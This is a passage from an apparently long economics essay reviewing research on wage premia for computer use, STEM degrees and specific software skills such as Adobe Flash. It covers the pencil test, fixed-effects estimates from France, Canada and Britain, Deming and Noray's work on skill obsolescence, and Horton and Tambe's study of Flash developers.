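The disappearance of the pencil premium is also weaker evidence that computer use itself raises wages than it looks. The share of workers who said they used a pen or pencil rose from 66 percent in 1991/92 to 92 percent in 1998/99. A quarter of the workforce is unlikely to have taken up writing in seven years, so the two survey rounds probably did not measure quite the same thing. Spitz-Oener found that in 1979 both pencil users and computer users were typically office workers, technicians and sales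 clerks. By 1998/99 pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians, masons and nurses. Pencil use was no longer a sign of an office job, and on DiNardo and Pischke's account that change alone would remove the premium.

Sitting at work still carried a wage premium of 6.5 log points in 1998/99, more than in 1985/86. Employers don't pay people for sitting, so the premium still reflected something about the job or the worker that the controls missed. The computer premium was more than twice as large, so computer use may have raised wages, but the comparison doesn't establish by how much.

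Spitz-Oener also estimated that computer users with a university degree gained about 14 log points more from computer use than users with no vocational training. DiNardo and Pischke had found the reverse in earlier surveys, where the premium shrank by 2 to 3 log points for each extra year of schooling. The American premium was also larger for graduates in the late 1990s. On average, computer users gained 13.8 log points, compared with an estimated 12.0 if all workers had used computers. If these estimates are right, people who had not yet started using computers should have expected to gain less than the measured premium.

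Spitz-Oener credits Kevin Lang with a further objection to reading too much into pencils. Computers could change wages even if employers pay nothing for the ability to use one, because they can make other skills more valuable. An engineer may earn more because computers do the arithmetic, while an arithmetic clerk who also has a computer earns less. The pencil test reveals little about this effect and bears instead on the narrower question of whether a person who learned the tool and changed nothing else would earn more.

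### The same workers over time

*Does Future PC Use Determine Our Wages Today?* (Anger and Schwarze, 2002) used 1985 to 1999 data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that follows the same people from year to year. It found a rather large computer premium when comparing different workers, but a much smaller or statistically insignificant one when following individuals. When the paper added a variable for whether a worker would use a computer in the future, that variable predicted current pay. A computer can't make someone more productive before they have it, so at least part of the premium must have existed before the computer arrived.

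*Money for Nothing and Your Chips for Free?* found a 7 percent wage premium for German computer users in 1997. With worker fixed effects, the premium was 1 percent and barely significant.

Spitz-Oener thinks estimates of this kind can be too low, because employers rarely cut wages, so someone who stops using a computer may keep the earlier pay rise. That could hide some of the effect, but it doesn't explain why people who later used computers already earned more.

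### The pencil test

To check any tool that is said to raise pay, a researcher can run the same comparison, with the same controls, on an ordinary tool that the same kind of worker uses but that gives employers no reason to pay more. For office software today, that might be a shared calendar or a video-call program. With job advertisements, a researcher can check whether those that mention e-mail also offer higher pay than those that don't. If the premium for the ordinary tool is about as large as the premium for the new one, the estimate gives no reason to learn the new one.

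When a new tool's premium is clearly larger than an old tool's, subtracting one from the other is right only if the two tools are equally good signs of a well-paid job. In the German data for 1991/92, subtracting the pencil premium from the computer premium gives 17.1 − 12.7 = 4.4 log points. With all the tools in one regression, the computer premium was 12.6 log points, almost three times as large.

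Finding no wage premium for a comparison tool proves very little when 92 percent of workers use it, or when its users are mostly masons and nurses. The tool should be common but not universal, and its users should resemble the new tool's users in occupation and schooling. Several comparison tools are better than one, as the chair in 1998/99 shows.

Two more checks are worth making where the data allow. If the skill is scarce, people who know the tool but don't use it at work should also earn the premium, although selection could produce the same result. People who will start using the tool next year should not already be earning the premium.

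The test would help interpret an early estimate of the AI wage premium. Büchel and Monsef (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the 2020 round of the German panel, when 37 percent of employees worked with AI applications. They found that these employees earned 4 percent more than others, however intensively they used AI. If AI skill explained the gap, heavy users should probably have earned more than occasional ones. The uniform premium seems more likely to reflect the kind of job people had, and it is smaller than the premium German pencil users earned within their own occupations in 1991/92.

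## What the computer premium paid for: France, Britain and Canada

The German surveys sampled different people each time, so they could not show how someone's pay changed after they started using a computer. Surveys in France, Canada and Britain followed the same workers over time. In all three countries computer users earned 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-users, but most estimates put the gain from starting to use a computer below 4 percent.

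### French workers before and after

In *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) followed French workers over time and matched them with their firms. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, but they were already better paid before they had computers. The total return to using a computer was 2 percent.

*Utilisation de l'informatique, salaire et risque de chômage*, by Gollac and Kramarz, is a longer account of this work, written for the French government's planning agency. The national statistics office interviewed the same employees in 1991, 1992 and 1993, and in 1993 it also asked whether they used a computer and when they had started. With controls like Krueger's, the premium in 1993 was 18 percent, close to the 21 percent he found for the United States in 1989.

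Most of the computer premium disappeared as Gollac and Kramarz added controls. The premium in monthly pay started at 17 percent and fell to 10 percent when they included other new equipment, such as fax machines and the Minitel (a terminal for online services over the telephone network). The Minitel had its own premium of 5 percent, although it took little skill to use. Controls for the employer's size, location and ownership and the worker's seniority reduced the computer premium to 6 percent, and controls for supervising other people reduced it to 4 percent. After they added 42 more variables on how the work was organised, it was 3 percent.

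With worker fixed effects, pay hardly rose when someone began using a computer. It then grew by 0.7 percent in the first year of computer experience and by less in each later year, reaching a total of about 2.5 percent after four or five years.

These estimates rely on people remembering when they started using computers, and wrong dates make the gain look smaller. Gollac and Kramarz calculated that if a quarter of users gave the wrong year, the estimate would be 26 percent too low, and if half did, 53 percent too low. They concluded that the true gain was certainly no more than 4 percent.

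Workers who began using industrial robots or numerically controlled machine tools, by contrast, got an immediate raise of about 4 percent, which shrank to nothing over about three years. This is a rare measurement of a tool premium eroding for the people who earned it. However, few workers used these machines, and the ordinary comparison between users and non-users found a premium of only about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant.

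The premium also depended on the kind of computer. People who started on a PC earned about 1.8 percent more immediately, while people who started on a terminal connected to a larger machine earned no more at first. Some of the new PC users had worked on terminals before. Gollac and Kramarz suggest that by 1993 employers may have been paying for the newest form of computing and no longer for computing in general, though they say this needs better data.

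### New and experienced users in Canada

Zoghi and Pabilonia's *Who gains from computer use?* uses a survey of Canadian employees interviewed in 1999 and again in 2000. Computer users earned 16.9 percent more than comparable workers, but the premium fell to 1.6 percent with worker fixed effects.

The 1.6 percent estimate combines the 6 percent of workers who started using a computer between the interviews with the 3 percent who stopped. A standard fixed-effects regression assumes that stopping lowers pay by as much as starting raises it. Workers who stopped lost no measurable pay, so including them pulled the estimate down. When Zoghi and Pabilonia estimated the two changes separately, workers who started gained 3.8 percent in the first year.

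A later paper, *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?* (Zoghi and Pabilonia, 2006), added a second group of workers, interviewed in 2001 and 2002, and looked only at people who did not use a computer at the first interview. Those who started using one gained 3.4 percent more in wages than those who did not. Controlling for promotions and changes of occupation lowered the gain to 3.0 percent. Comparing workers within the same workplace instead gave 3.6 percent.

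The gains varied widely between workers. Starting to use a computer raised pay by 12.9 percent for people with an advanced degree and 8.6 percent for those with a bachelor's degree, but had no measurable effect on pay for people with a high-school diploma or less. Managers and professionals gained over 9 percent.

The gain also depended on the software a worker mainly used. It was 13.2 percent for data analysis, 6.1 percent for computer-assisted design and 5.9 percent for word processing, and small and statistically insignificant for e-mail and web browsing. This fits Krueger's view that his high premium for e-mail came from the senior executives who used it. But the estimates for particular programs are based on few people. The gain for communications software was a statistically significant 6.9 percent when estimated from the first group of workers alone.

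Zoghi and Pabilonia controlled for each worker's pay in the previous year, which stands in for talent and other lasting traits. People who had used a computer at both interviews earned 8.3 percent more than people who had never used one at work, and new users earned 4.2 percent more. Among high-school graduates, continuing users earned 10.6 percent more, but new users gained nothing.

One explanation is that learning takes time and workers pay for part of it through lower wages. New users who had worked with computers in earlier jobs gained 5 percent in the first year, while complete beginners gained 2.9 percent. New users whose employer trained them gained about 3 percent, and those without employer training gained about 4. These differences are too imprecise to show whether the explanation is right. The 8.3 percent estimate is also probably too high, because a single year's pay measures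 ability imperfectly and some selection likely remains.

Two other studies of Canadian workers found broadly similar results. Pabilonia and Zoghi's *Returning to the Returns to Computer Use* used a different method to deal with selection and found that pay rose with computer experience, but not with merely having a computer. Dostie and Trépanier's *Returns to Computer Use and Organizational Practices of the Firm* (2004) controlled for lasting differences between workers and between firms. It found a small premium whose size depended on how the firm organised its work.

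### A British generation from 1991 to 2000

The British study covers nine years instead of one or two, and it reaches a more favourable conclusion about computers. *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain* (Dolton and Makepeace, 2004) uses a survey of people born in one week of 1958. It compares 2,707 men and 987 women who worked full-time in both 1991, at age 33, and 2000, at age 42. The share using a computer at work rose from 60 to 75 percent.

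Dolton and Makepeace controlled for reading and mathematics scores from age 11, qualifications, skills, occupation and industry. Men who used computers still earned about 14 percent more than men who didn't, and women who used them earned about 10 percent more than women who didn't. When Dolton and Makepeace looked at changes in the same person's pay, the premium was 8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men, and the figure for men is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

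They then divided people by when they had used a computer. The table shows how much more each group earned, in log points, than people who used no computer in either year.

| Used a computer at work | Men, 1991 | Men, 2000 | Women, 1991 | Women, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both years | 18.3 | 21.4 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Only in 2000 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 |
| Only in 1991 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 8.8 |

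Men who started using a computer between the two surveys already earned 7.9 log points more in 1991, when they had no computer. By 2000 their lead had grown by only 1.4 points. Women who started gained much more. Their lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 1991 and 14.1 points in 2000.

Among men who used a computer in both years, the premium did not decline. Dolton and Makepeace think that about 8 or 9 points of it reflect ability or other unrecorded traits and that 11 to 13 percent is a real return to early computer use. This second estimate assumes that early users had the same unrecorded advantages as men who started later, which is doubtful because employers probably gave the first computers to the workers they rated highest. If so, some of the 11 to 13 percent also reflects selection.

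Dolton and Makepeace also found that men who stopped using computers lost about 8.5 log points relative to men who never used them. But only about 110 men, or 4 percent, stopped, and their pay grew less than a fifth as fast as other men's. A setback at work could explain both why they stopped using computers and why their pay grew so slowly.

The results for women depend heavily on the method. *Computer Use and the Wage Structure in Austria* (Hofer and Riedel, 2003) reports that an earlier version of the British study estimated the return at 8 percent for men and an insignificant 2 percent for women. The published version estimates it at 10 to 12 percent for women.

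### What fixed effects miss

Oosterbeek and Ponce (2009) found a larger gain outside the rich countries, in urban Ecuador. Workers who started using a computer got an average raise of about 10 percent, while those who started using desk materials got none, so the gain passes a version of the pencil test. The table compares each country's ordinary premium with the estimate from following the same workers.

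| Country | Users compared with non-users | Same workers over time |
|---|---|---|
| France | 15–20% | 2% |
| Canada | 17% | 1.6% |
| Britain, men | 14% | 1.5% |
| Britain, women | 10% | 8% |
| Ecuador | up to 67% | about 10% |

For France, Canada and British men, the second estimate is about a tenth of the first. Selection explains much of the difference but may not explain all of it, because fixed effects can miss part of a real return.

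Fixed effects measure changes, so a premium that a worker has in both years cancels out. Experienced users also distort the estimate for beginners. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 30 never use a computer, 60 use one in both years and 10 start in the second year. Starting raises pay by 4 percent, and another year of experience raises existing users' pay by 2 percent. The regression compares the 10 starters with all the others, whose pay rose by 1.3 percent on average, so it gives a return of 2.7 percent instead of 4. Zoghi and Pabilonia avoided this error by leaving out existing users.

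Gains that come with a new job are harder to measure. The Canadian comparisons included only people who stayed at the same workplace, and Gollac and Kramarz say their results are reliable only for people who had not changed employer since first using a computer. They also say their method cannot describe very long-run effects.

The British data give a partial check because they cover nine years, which leaves time for gains to appear, and include people who changed employers. Women's gains fit the idea of a delayed return, but men who started using a computer had gained almost nothing by 2000. Controlling for occupation, industry and employer size may have hidden gains from moving to a better kind of job.

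Promotions, by contrast, can make the return look too large, and Gollac and Kramarz think this probably happened in France. In Canada, the return fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent after controlling for promotions and changes of occupation, which suggests that the overstatement there was modest.

A typical worker who started using a computer in the 1990s probably gained 2 to 4 percent in pay in the first few years. Experienced users may have gained up to about 8 percent, though that estimate is less certain. The rest of the premium of 15 percent or more was mostly pay these workers would have received anyway.

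### Computer, writing and mathematical skills

Following workers over time shows what happened when they got a computer, but not which skill employers were paying for. A 1997 British survey recorded how important computers were in a person's job, how advanced the use was and how effectively the person used them. Using these data, Borghans and ter Weel found in *Do We Need Computer Skills to Use a Computer?* that computer skills brought no significant return for most types of use.

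*Are Computer Skills the New Basic Skills?* (Borghans and ter Weel, 2003) found that, among people who used computers in the same way, those who used them more effectively did not earn substantially more. People who could write documents or carry out mathematical analyses did earn significantly more. Because the study compares different workers, some of the reward for writing and mathematics could reflect selection. Selection would normally have made the most capable computer users look better paid too, which makes the lack of a substantial reward for computer skill more striking.

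Interviews with French workers and managers fit this result. Gollac and Kramarz report that only half of computer users had received any training, and half of those had trained for less than a week. Workers who learned more about computers than their employer needed were rarely rewarded for it. One manager compared knowing Word or Excel to being able to read or having a driving licence. The same manager thought that knowing SAP, an expensive accounting and planning system that large firms were then installing, would help staff find their next job.

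Borghans and ter Weel, as Hofer and Riedel summarise them, argue that high pay leads to computer use instead of the other way round. Suppose a computer costs an employer £5 a day and saves any worker half an hour a day. It is worth buying for someone who earns £20 an hour, because it saves £10 of their time, but not for someone who earns £6 an hour, because it saves only £3. Employers would then give computers to their better-paid workers first, even if those workers were no better at using them.

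### How computers raised the value of other skills

Spitz-Oener explained the German premium with an idea from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. As Hofer and Riedel summarize it, computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in solving problems and dealing with others.

If an analyst needs five hours of calculation and three hours of interpretation to write a report, a colleague who interprets twice as fast takes 6.5 hours instead of 8 and produces 23 percent more. Suppose a computer then cuts everyone's calculation time by 80 percent. The analyst now takes 4 hours and the faster interpreter 2.5, so the interpreter produces 60 percent more. For someone who calculates twice as fast as the analyst, the advantage falls from 45 percent to 14 percent. The computer has made fast interpretation more valuable and fast calculation less so, even though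 everyone uses it equally well.

A bank that introduced digital images of cheques shows both effects. Zoghi and Pabilonia, citing a case study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, report that staff who dealt with problem cheques began spending more time solving problems and less on repetitive work. The bank cut the number of staff who processed ordinary deposits, but the skills required for that job stayed the same.

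Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that shifts of this kind explain about 30 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers in the United States between 1970 and 1998. They attributed more than half of the shift caused by computers to changes in tasks within occupations. The skills an occupation rewarded could therefore change even for someone who stayed in it.

The Canadian gains for graduates, managers and data analysts fit this account, but the evidence on education is mixed. In France, the premium from comparing users with non-users was close to 10 percent for the least educated workers and about zero for everyone else. Following the same workers over time showed that even the 10 percent came from selection. Hofer and Riedel found that computer premia in Austria were smaller for people in higher positions. Borghans and ter Weel found that complementary skills did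 not explain why computer users earned more. These findings are consistent with the task account, because employers may pay more for good judgment whether or not a worker has a computer. The gain would then show up as a higher return to judgment or education, not as a computer premium.

The extra pay may also have been for social skills. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2015) found that since 1980 employment and wages in the United States had grown most in occupations that require both high cognitive skill and high social skill. Employment had fallen in occupations that require a lot of mathematics but little contact with people. Deming argues that people with good social skills can divide work among themselves more easily, which matters most in jobs that computers cannot reduce to a routine. These figures describe occupations and don't isolate the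 effect of computers from other changes since 1980. They suggest that mathematical skill, which was clearly rewarded in the British data, was not enough on its own to protect an occupation from job losses.

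## Engineering and computer science degrees in the United States

Most people could learn to use an office computer in weeks, and most of the pay gap between users and non-users turned out to have other causes. An engineering or computer science degree takes about four years, so a rush of new learners can't quickly erode its wage premium, but the premium can still shrink if employers stop needing what the graduates learned. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) is the most detailed measurement of this kind of skill obsolescence. It estimates how fast the skills required in each occupation change, then compares the pay of graduates of different ages.

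### Measuring how fast a job changes

Deming and Noray used job advertisements that the firm Burning Glass Technologies had collected from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. The firm's software turned each advertisement into a list of required skills, nine on average. For every occupation, Deming and Noray calculated the share of advertisements that mentioned each skill in 2007 and in 2019, and added up the differences:

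skill change = sum over all skills of |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

If 60 percent of job advertisements for an occupation mentioned a software program in 2007 and 10 percent did in 2019, that program adds 0.5 to the score. Deming and Noray also scaled the score to account for advertisements getting longer.

The *Online Appendix* to Deming (2020) lists scores for about 300 occupations, based on how much the skills in their job advertisements changed. The average score is 3.01. Web developers have the highest, 6.29, which is about what an occupation would get if its average advertisement swapped three of its skills for three others. Elementary school teachers score 1.43 and bus drivers 1.03.

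Among job advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation, about 29 percent in 2019 required at least one new skill, meaning one that was absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. In computer and mathematical jobs, the figure was 47 percent. About a third of the overall turnover in required skills came from specific software.

In most occupations, employers asked for new skills less often when they wanted experienced people. In computer and engineering jobs, employers asked for new skills in about 41 percent of advertisements, whether the job was entry-level or required 12 years of experience. An engineer who started work in 2007 and changed jobs in 2019 therefore often needed skills that employers had not asked for in 2007.

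The measure can miss changes in licensed professions. If medical schools change what they teach, hospitals may not need to mention it in their advertisements, so medicine may look more stable than it is.

### Learning against obsolescence

Deming and Noray's model treats pay growth as a race between learning on the job and obsolescence. A worker's pay in year t of a career is

pay = w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

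H is the skill the worker brings from school, a is the amount the worker learns each year, and w is what the career pays for a unit of skill. Δ (delta) is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The part in square brackets grows with experience, while the last part shrinks as old tasks disappear.

Suppose a graduate can choose between a fast-changing career, where H is 70 and 3 percent of tasks are new each year, and a slow-changing one, where H is 50 and 1 percent are new. The graduate learns 5 units of skill a year in either career, and each unit pays $1,000.

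| Year of career | Fast-changing career | Slow-changing career | Premium for the fast-changing career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| 6 | $81,600 | $71,300 | 14% |
| 11 | $88,500 | $90,400 | −2% |

In the model, the fast-changing career pays more at the start because school taught skills that employers want immediately. Its pay then grows more slowly, and by year 11 the graduate would do better to switch. A slower learner, who learns only 2 units a year, would still earn more in the fast-changing career in year 11, $66,400 against $63,300. The model predicts that fast learners leave first because they lose more when their skills become obsolete.

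A shrinking premium is also weak evidence of obsolescence. Under the formula, the premium in this example would fall from 40 to 20 percent by year 11 even if no tasks ever changed in either career, because workers in both careers add the same amount of learning to different starting points.

*Practice Makes Perfect* applies a similar model to generative AI. AI can make experience more valuable, but it also reduces the value of know-how tied to the old way of doing a task, and late in a career the loss can outweigh the gain.

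### How far the premium falls

*STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), the working paper that preceded the published article, reported an often-repeated finding that the premium for applied technical degrees falls by more than 50 percent in the first decade of working life. The raw figures support this, with engineering and computer science graduates earning 44 percent more than graduates outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at age 24 and 14 percent more at 35. With controls, the premium was 39 percent at 23 to 24, 26 percent at 30 and 17.5 percent at 40, so it took somewhat longer than a decade to halve.

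The published article reports a premium of about 45 percent early in the career and 33 percent by age 50, a fall of about a quarter, and does not repeat the claim in the working paper version. That version covers US-born men and compares them with all graduates outside STEM. The published article includes women and immigrants, and its comparison group is largely education, humanities and health graduates.

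If a premium shrinks by a constant proportion each year, its half-life is

half-life = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(early premium ÷ later premium)

Over the 26 years from age 24 to 50, the published figure gives a half-life of 26 × 0.693 ÷ ln(45/33) = 18.0 ÷ 0.310, or about 58 years. The table applies the same formula to Deming and Noray's other estimates.

| Comparison | Early premium | Later premium | Approximate half-life |
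|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science graduates (published) | 45% in the mid-20s | 33% at 50 | 58 years |
| The same subjects, men only (working paper) | 39% at 23–24 | 17.5% at 40 | 14 years |
| Fast-changing subjects against slower ones, without education graduates (published) | 52% at 24 | 16% at 50 | 15 years |
| Graduates of other subjects working in computer and engineering jobs (published) | about 40% | 20% within a decade | 10 years |

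Including education graduates makes a large difference because most become teachers. Public schools pay teachers on fixed scales that rise with seniority, whatever happens to the value of their skills. With education graduates included, the premium for fast-changing subjects fell only from 30 to 20 percent.

The earnings advantage fades fastest in technical jobs, whatever the worker studied. Engineering and computer science graduates in other jobs saw their advantage grow with age. Deming and Noray conclude that the decline is tied to the jobs rather than the degrees, as one would expect if changing tasks caused it.

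Engineers' pay rises even as their wage premium shrinks. In Deming's figures, the average engineering or computer science graduate earned about $48,700 at 24 and $105,700 at 40, in 2016 dollars, while the average social science graduate earned about $34,400 and $99,600. The raw gap shrank from 41 to 6 percent because social science graduates' pay nearly tripled.

By contrast, graduates in pure science, such as biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, earned no more than graduates outside STEM at first in the working paper, but 12 percent more at 40 and 16 percent more at 50. They go into a wide range of jobs, most of which change at an ordinary speed. Part of the rise in their premium is a return to more schooling, since 52 percent of them had a graduate degree by age 35, compared with 28 percent of the applied graduates, and the rise was flatter when Deming and Noray left out people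 with graduate degrees.

### Leaving technical jobs

The model also predicts that people leave fast-changing jobs as they gain experience. Among engineering and computer science graduates, 59 percent worked in computer or engineering jobs at age 26, compared with 41 percent at age 50. Management jobs outside technical fields accounted for almost all of the difference.

Much of the applied graduates' movement into management is probably ordinary promotion rather than a response to obsolescence, since graduates of other subjects also become managers. In the working paper, the share of men who were managers rose from 6.5 percent in their early 20s to 27.5 percent at 50 among applied graduates, and from 10 to 26 percent among graduates outside STEM.

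Test-score data fit the model better. In two longitudinal surveys of young Americans, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on an armed forces aptitude test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to work in STEM at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34.

Because of this sorting, the estimated 10-year half-life of the premium for technical jobs could be too short. If the most capable people leave technical work first, those who remain at 40 are less capable on average than the group that started. The premium would then fall with age even if nobody's skills had lost value.

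### Following the same graduates

A larger problem is that Deming and Noray's main data, the American Community Survey for 2009 to 2017, record each person only once, so the 24-year-olds and the 50-year-olds graduated a generation apart. Suppose 1980s graduates earned a premium of 33 percent for life, and 2010s graduates earned 45 percent for life. The survey would show the premium falling from 45 to 33 percent with age, although nobody's premium had fallen.

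Choi, Kinsler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *College Majors and Earnings Growth*. They first reproduced Deming and Noray's published result exactly, then linked the same survey respondents to government earnings records from 27 states, which gave them about 18 years of earnings per person between 1985 and 2019. The table shows how the premium for engineering and computer science changed between ages 23–24 and 49–50.

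| Method | Change in premium, log points |
|---|---|
| Survey, each person once | −16.7 |
| Earnings records, all years for each person | −3.2 |
| With worker fixed effects | +7.1 |
| Also controlling for graduate degrees and quarters worked | +2.2 |

Only one of the three estimates from earnings records, a gain of 7.1 log points, is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only narrowly. Over a career, the earnings of engineers and computer scientists kept pace with those of graduates of the same age in other subjects.

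Choi and colleagues trace the difference to newer graduates starting with a larger premium. The premium for engineering and computer science graduates born in 1988 or later was about 12 log points higher than for those born in the late 1960s. One reason may be selection, as the share of graduates from the 100 most selective colleges who had engineering or computer science degrees rose from 12.6 percent in 1992 to 20.2 percent in 2019. Another may be that students moved from general, electrical and mechanical engineering towards computing. Choi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

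Rising demand for engineers over these decades could also have hidden some obsolescence by raising pay for both younger and older engineers. In a version without fixed effects, Choi and colleagues let each subject's premium vary from period to period, and the estimated fall grew only from 6.4 to 8.7 log points.

Other evidence mostly agrees with theirs. Andrews, Imberman and colleagues (2024), in *The Returns to College Major Choice*, followed Texas students from school into work, and Choi and colleagues report that wages grew faster for the engineering graduates among these students than for the liberal arts graduates. In the 2026 version of *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, published by the Census Bureau, earnings growth for engineering and computer science is comparable to or faster than for other subjects.

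The main counterevidence comes from the working paper's two surveys of young Americans. In these surveys, applied STEM graduates earned 21 to 24 percent more than graduates outside STEM at ages 23 to 26, and 5 to 12 percent more at ages 31 to 34. Both surveys cover the full age range, so differences between generations cannot explain the fall in the premium as easily, but the samples are small.

Choi and colleagues find the evidence on changing job skills persuasive, and their results don't contradict it. Graduates may lose old skills and learn new ones fast enough to keep their position. The earnings records also don't include occupations, so nobody has yet used them to test whether the premium falls for people who stay in technical jobs. For the degree itself, the half-lives of 14 and 58 years probably reflect differences between generations more than losses over a career.

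### The newest graduates and everyone else

The premium for new graduates stayed high, whether or not it fell for each cohort over time. In the model, the premium can fall within each cohort and stay high for new graduates because universities keep updating what they teach. Each new class arrives with skills that employers currently want and that are still scarce among older workers.

If the published figures are taken at face value, every graduating class starts with a wage premium of 45 percent, which falls to 33 percent by age 50. Yearly surveys would still show a steady premium, of 45 percent among new graduates and about 39 percent among graduates of all ages, even though each graduate's premium was shrinking. The American premium for using a computer at work may have stayed steady for the same reason.

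The premium on a cohort is therefore a different quantity from the premium on the most up-to-date workers. The cohort's premium is the better guide for someone who plans to learn a skill once, because only people who keep learning can earn the premium on current skills.

Deming and Noray also found that the extra wage premium for young STEM workers relative to older ones was largest when the skills required in STEM jobs were changing fastest. They used American wage data from 1974 onwards and measured skill change over the same period from newspaper job advertisements. In the late 1970s, when technical jobs changed slowly, workers aged 23 to 26 had almost no extra premium. As personal computers arrived and skill change in STEM jobs more than doubled, the extra premium rose to 18 percent in 1979–1983 and 24 percent in 1983–1988. It fell to 8 percent by 1994–1998, when the jobs were changing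 more slowly again. The premium for STEM jobs as a whole stayed near 24 percent throughout.

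## Two software skills: Adobe Flash and Hadoop

An engineering degree teaches many skills, and when some become obsolete, graduates can learn others and keep their pay. A specialist in a single program has less to fall back on. For two programs popular around 2010, pay did not follow demand. Adobe Flash lost most of its market in five years, but its specialists' hourly pay did not fall. Employers increasingly asked for Hadoop and related tools, but the wage premium for them disappeared.

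### The end of Flash

Flash was a set of tools for making games, animated advertisements and interactive applications for the web. Developers had to learn its programming language, ActionScript, and Adobe's design software, which took months or years even for people who could already program. On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, announced in an open letter that Apple would not support Flash on the iPhone, iPod or iPad. Android phones began dropping built-in support after an announcement in late 2011, and in 2017 Adobe said it would end all support by the end of 2020.

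*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) examines how the letter affected Flash developers. The data come from an online labour market where employers post short projects and freelancers apply. Employers label each opening with the skills it needs, and a digital punch clock records the hours, so the data show both hourly pay and hours worked for each skill.

Flash openings fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015, halving about every two years. Before the letter, they had moved in step with openings for PHP, another web programming language that stayed popular.

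Average hourly pay for Flash hires stayed about level with pay for PHP hires, although it should have dropped if the same people had competed for the remaining Flash jobs. The number of applicants per opening hardly changed, and employers did not find openings easier to fill.

The relative wage for Flash skills stayed the same because workers left about as fast as the jobs did. Soon after the letter, more people were leaving Flash work than starting it, even though openings were still plentiful. Departures peaked about five months after the letter. Total Flash hours fell, but the number of active Flash workers fell faster, so the average worker who stayed went from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60.

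A steady average could still hide losses if the best-paid specialists stayed and everyone else left. Horton and Tambe therefore compared 1,397 workers who had done Flash projects before the letter with 1,342 similar workers who had not, using worker fixed effects. They counted all of each person's work on the site, including projects unrelated to Flash. The letter had no measurable effect on hourly pay, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large one.

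People with some Flash experience did work about 10 percent fewer hours than the comparison group in months when they worked at all. The estimated loss was about 20 percent for those who had worked only on Flash, even though they sent out about 10 percent more applications. The estimates for hours are less precise than those for pay, but the gap showed no sign of closing in the two years after the letter.

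### Who left and who stayed

Outcomes also varied by age around the average. Horton and Tambe estimated workers' ages from the year they finished school and divided the workers into thirds by age. The oldest third had large losses in both hourly pay and hours worked. The youngest third had no losses in either and may have gained slightly.

Flash developers who also knew C++ or Java earned higher hourly pay after the letter than those who did not. Developers who knew HTML5, the web standard that replaced Flash for many purposes, worked more hours. Those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products kept their hourly pay but worked fewer hours.

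On projects that did not use Flash, experience with Flash raised pay about two thirds as much as experience with other skills did. Leaving Flash was therefore costly, especially for people with years of experience in it.

In 2017 Horton and Tambe also surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still on the site. About 65 percent had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies. About half said their Flash hours had fallen significantly, and about 30 percent said their Flash wages had. The reported fall in wages does not fit well with the steady hourly pay in the records. The question asked about "overall wages", so respondents may have been thinking of their total earnings from Flash, and they were recalling changes over seven years. Some instead remembered offers for Flash work rising as developers became harder to find.

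### Why a dying skill may need a premium

Workers left before pay fell because a Flash job had offered both a wage and experience that would help them earn more later. *The Death of a Technical Skill*, as published in 2025, treats the future value of that experience as compensation on top of the wage. Apple's letter sharply reduced that value, so a Flash project at the same hourly rate immediately became a worse deal.

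The survey suggests that developers put a high value on such experience. They rated online forums and learning on the job as the best ways to pick up a new technology, and classroom courses as the least useful. When they bid on projects that used a skill new to them, they cut their price by about 40 percent on average. Part of the discount reflects a beginner's slower work, and the rest is what the developer gives up to learn.

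Horton and Tambe's model shows how this can raise pay in a dying skill. Each person works for two periods. In the first, a beginner produces only a fraction y of what an experienced worker produces and earns that fraction of the full wage. After one period the worker is fully productive in that skill, but would have to start again as a beginner in any other. If the dying skill will be worthless in the second period, newcomers choose it only if

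wage in the dying skill ÷ wage in the other skill = 1 + β × (1 − y) ÷ y

Here β (beta) is what a dollar earned in the second period is worth to the worker today.

Suppose the other skill pays $50 an hour, y is 0.8 and β is 0.9. A newcomer to the other skill earns $40 an hour now and $50 later. A newcomer to the dying skill has to start again in the second period and earns $40 then. That $10 loss is worth $9 today, so newcomers to the dying skill must earn $49 now to be equally well off. The full wage in the dying skill must therefore be $49 ÷ 0.8 = $61.25, which is 22.5 percent more than the other skill pays.

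The premium appears only if employers still need newcomers, which with these numbers requires demand to fall by less than about a third in one period. If demand falls faster, employers can manage with the people who already know the skill. Pay can then drop as low as what those people could earn as beginners elsewhere, which is $40 an hour, or 20 percent less than the other skill pays.

Horton and Tambe think Flash was closer to the first case, because some newcomers kept arriving after the letter. Openings fell by about 28 percent a year, so the conclusion depends partly on how long a beginner takes to become experienced. Flash pay was steady, which is between the two outcomes. The model assumes employers buy the same amount of work at any price, and the premium would be smaller if some stopped using Flash as it became more expensive.

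Workers' bids support the model more directly. After the letter, younger and middle-aged Flash developers asked for more money on Flash projects than on other projects, while the oldest group asked for about the same on both. Older workers have fewer years left to use a new skill, so they lose less by staying with an old one. Some of the difference could also reflect taste, since developers often have strong feelings about their tools.

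Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that employers cannot easily save money by sticking with old technology, because workers avoid it unless they get a substantial premium. A worker who sees high pay for an ageing skill should be careful, because the pay may be compensation for learning something that will soon be useless.

### What steady pay can hide

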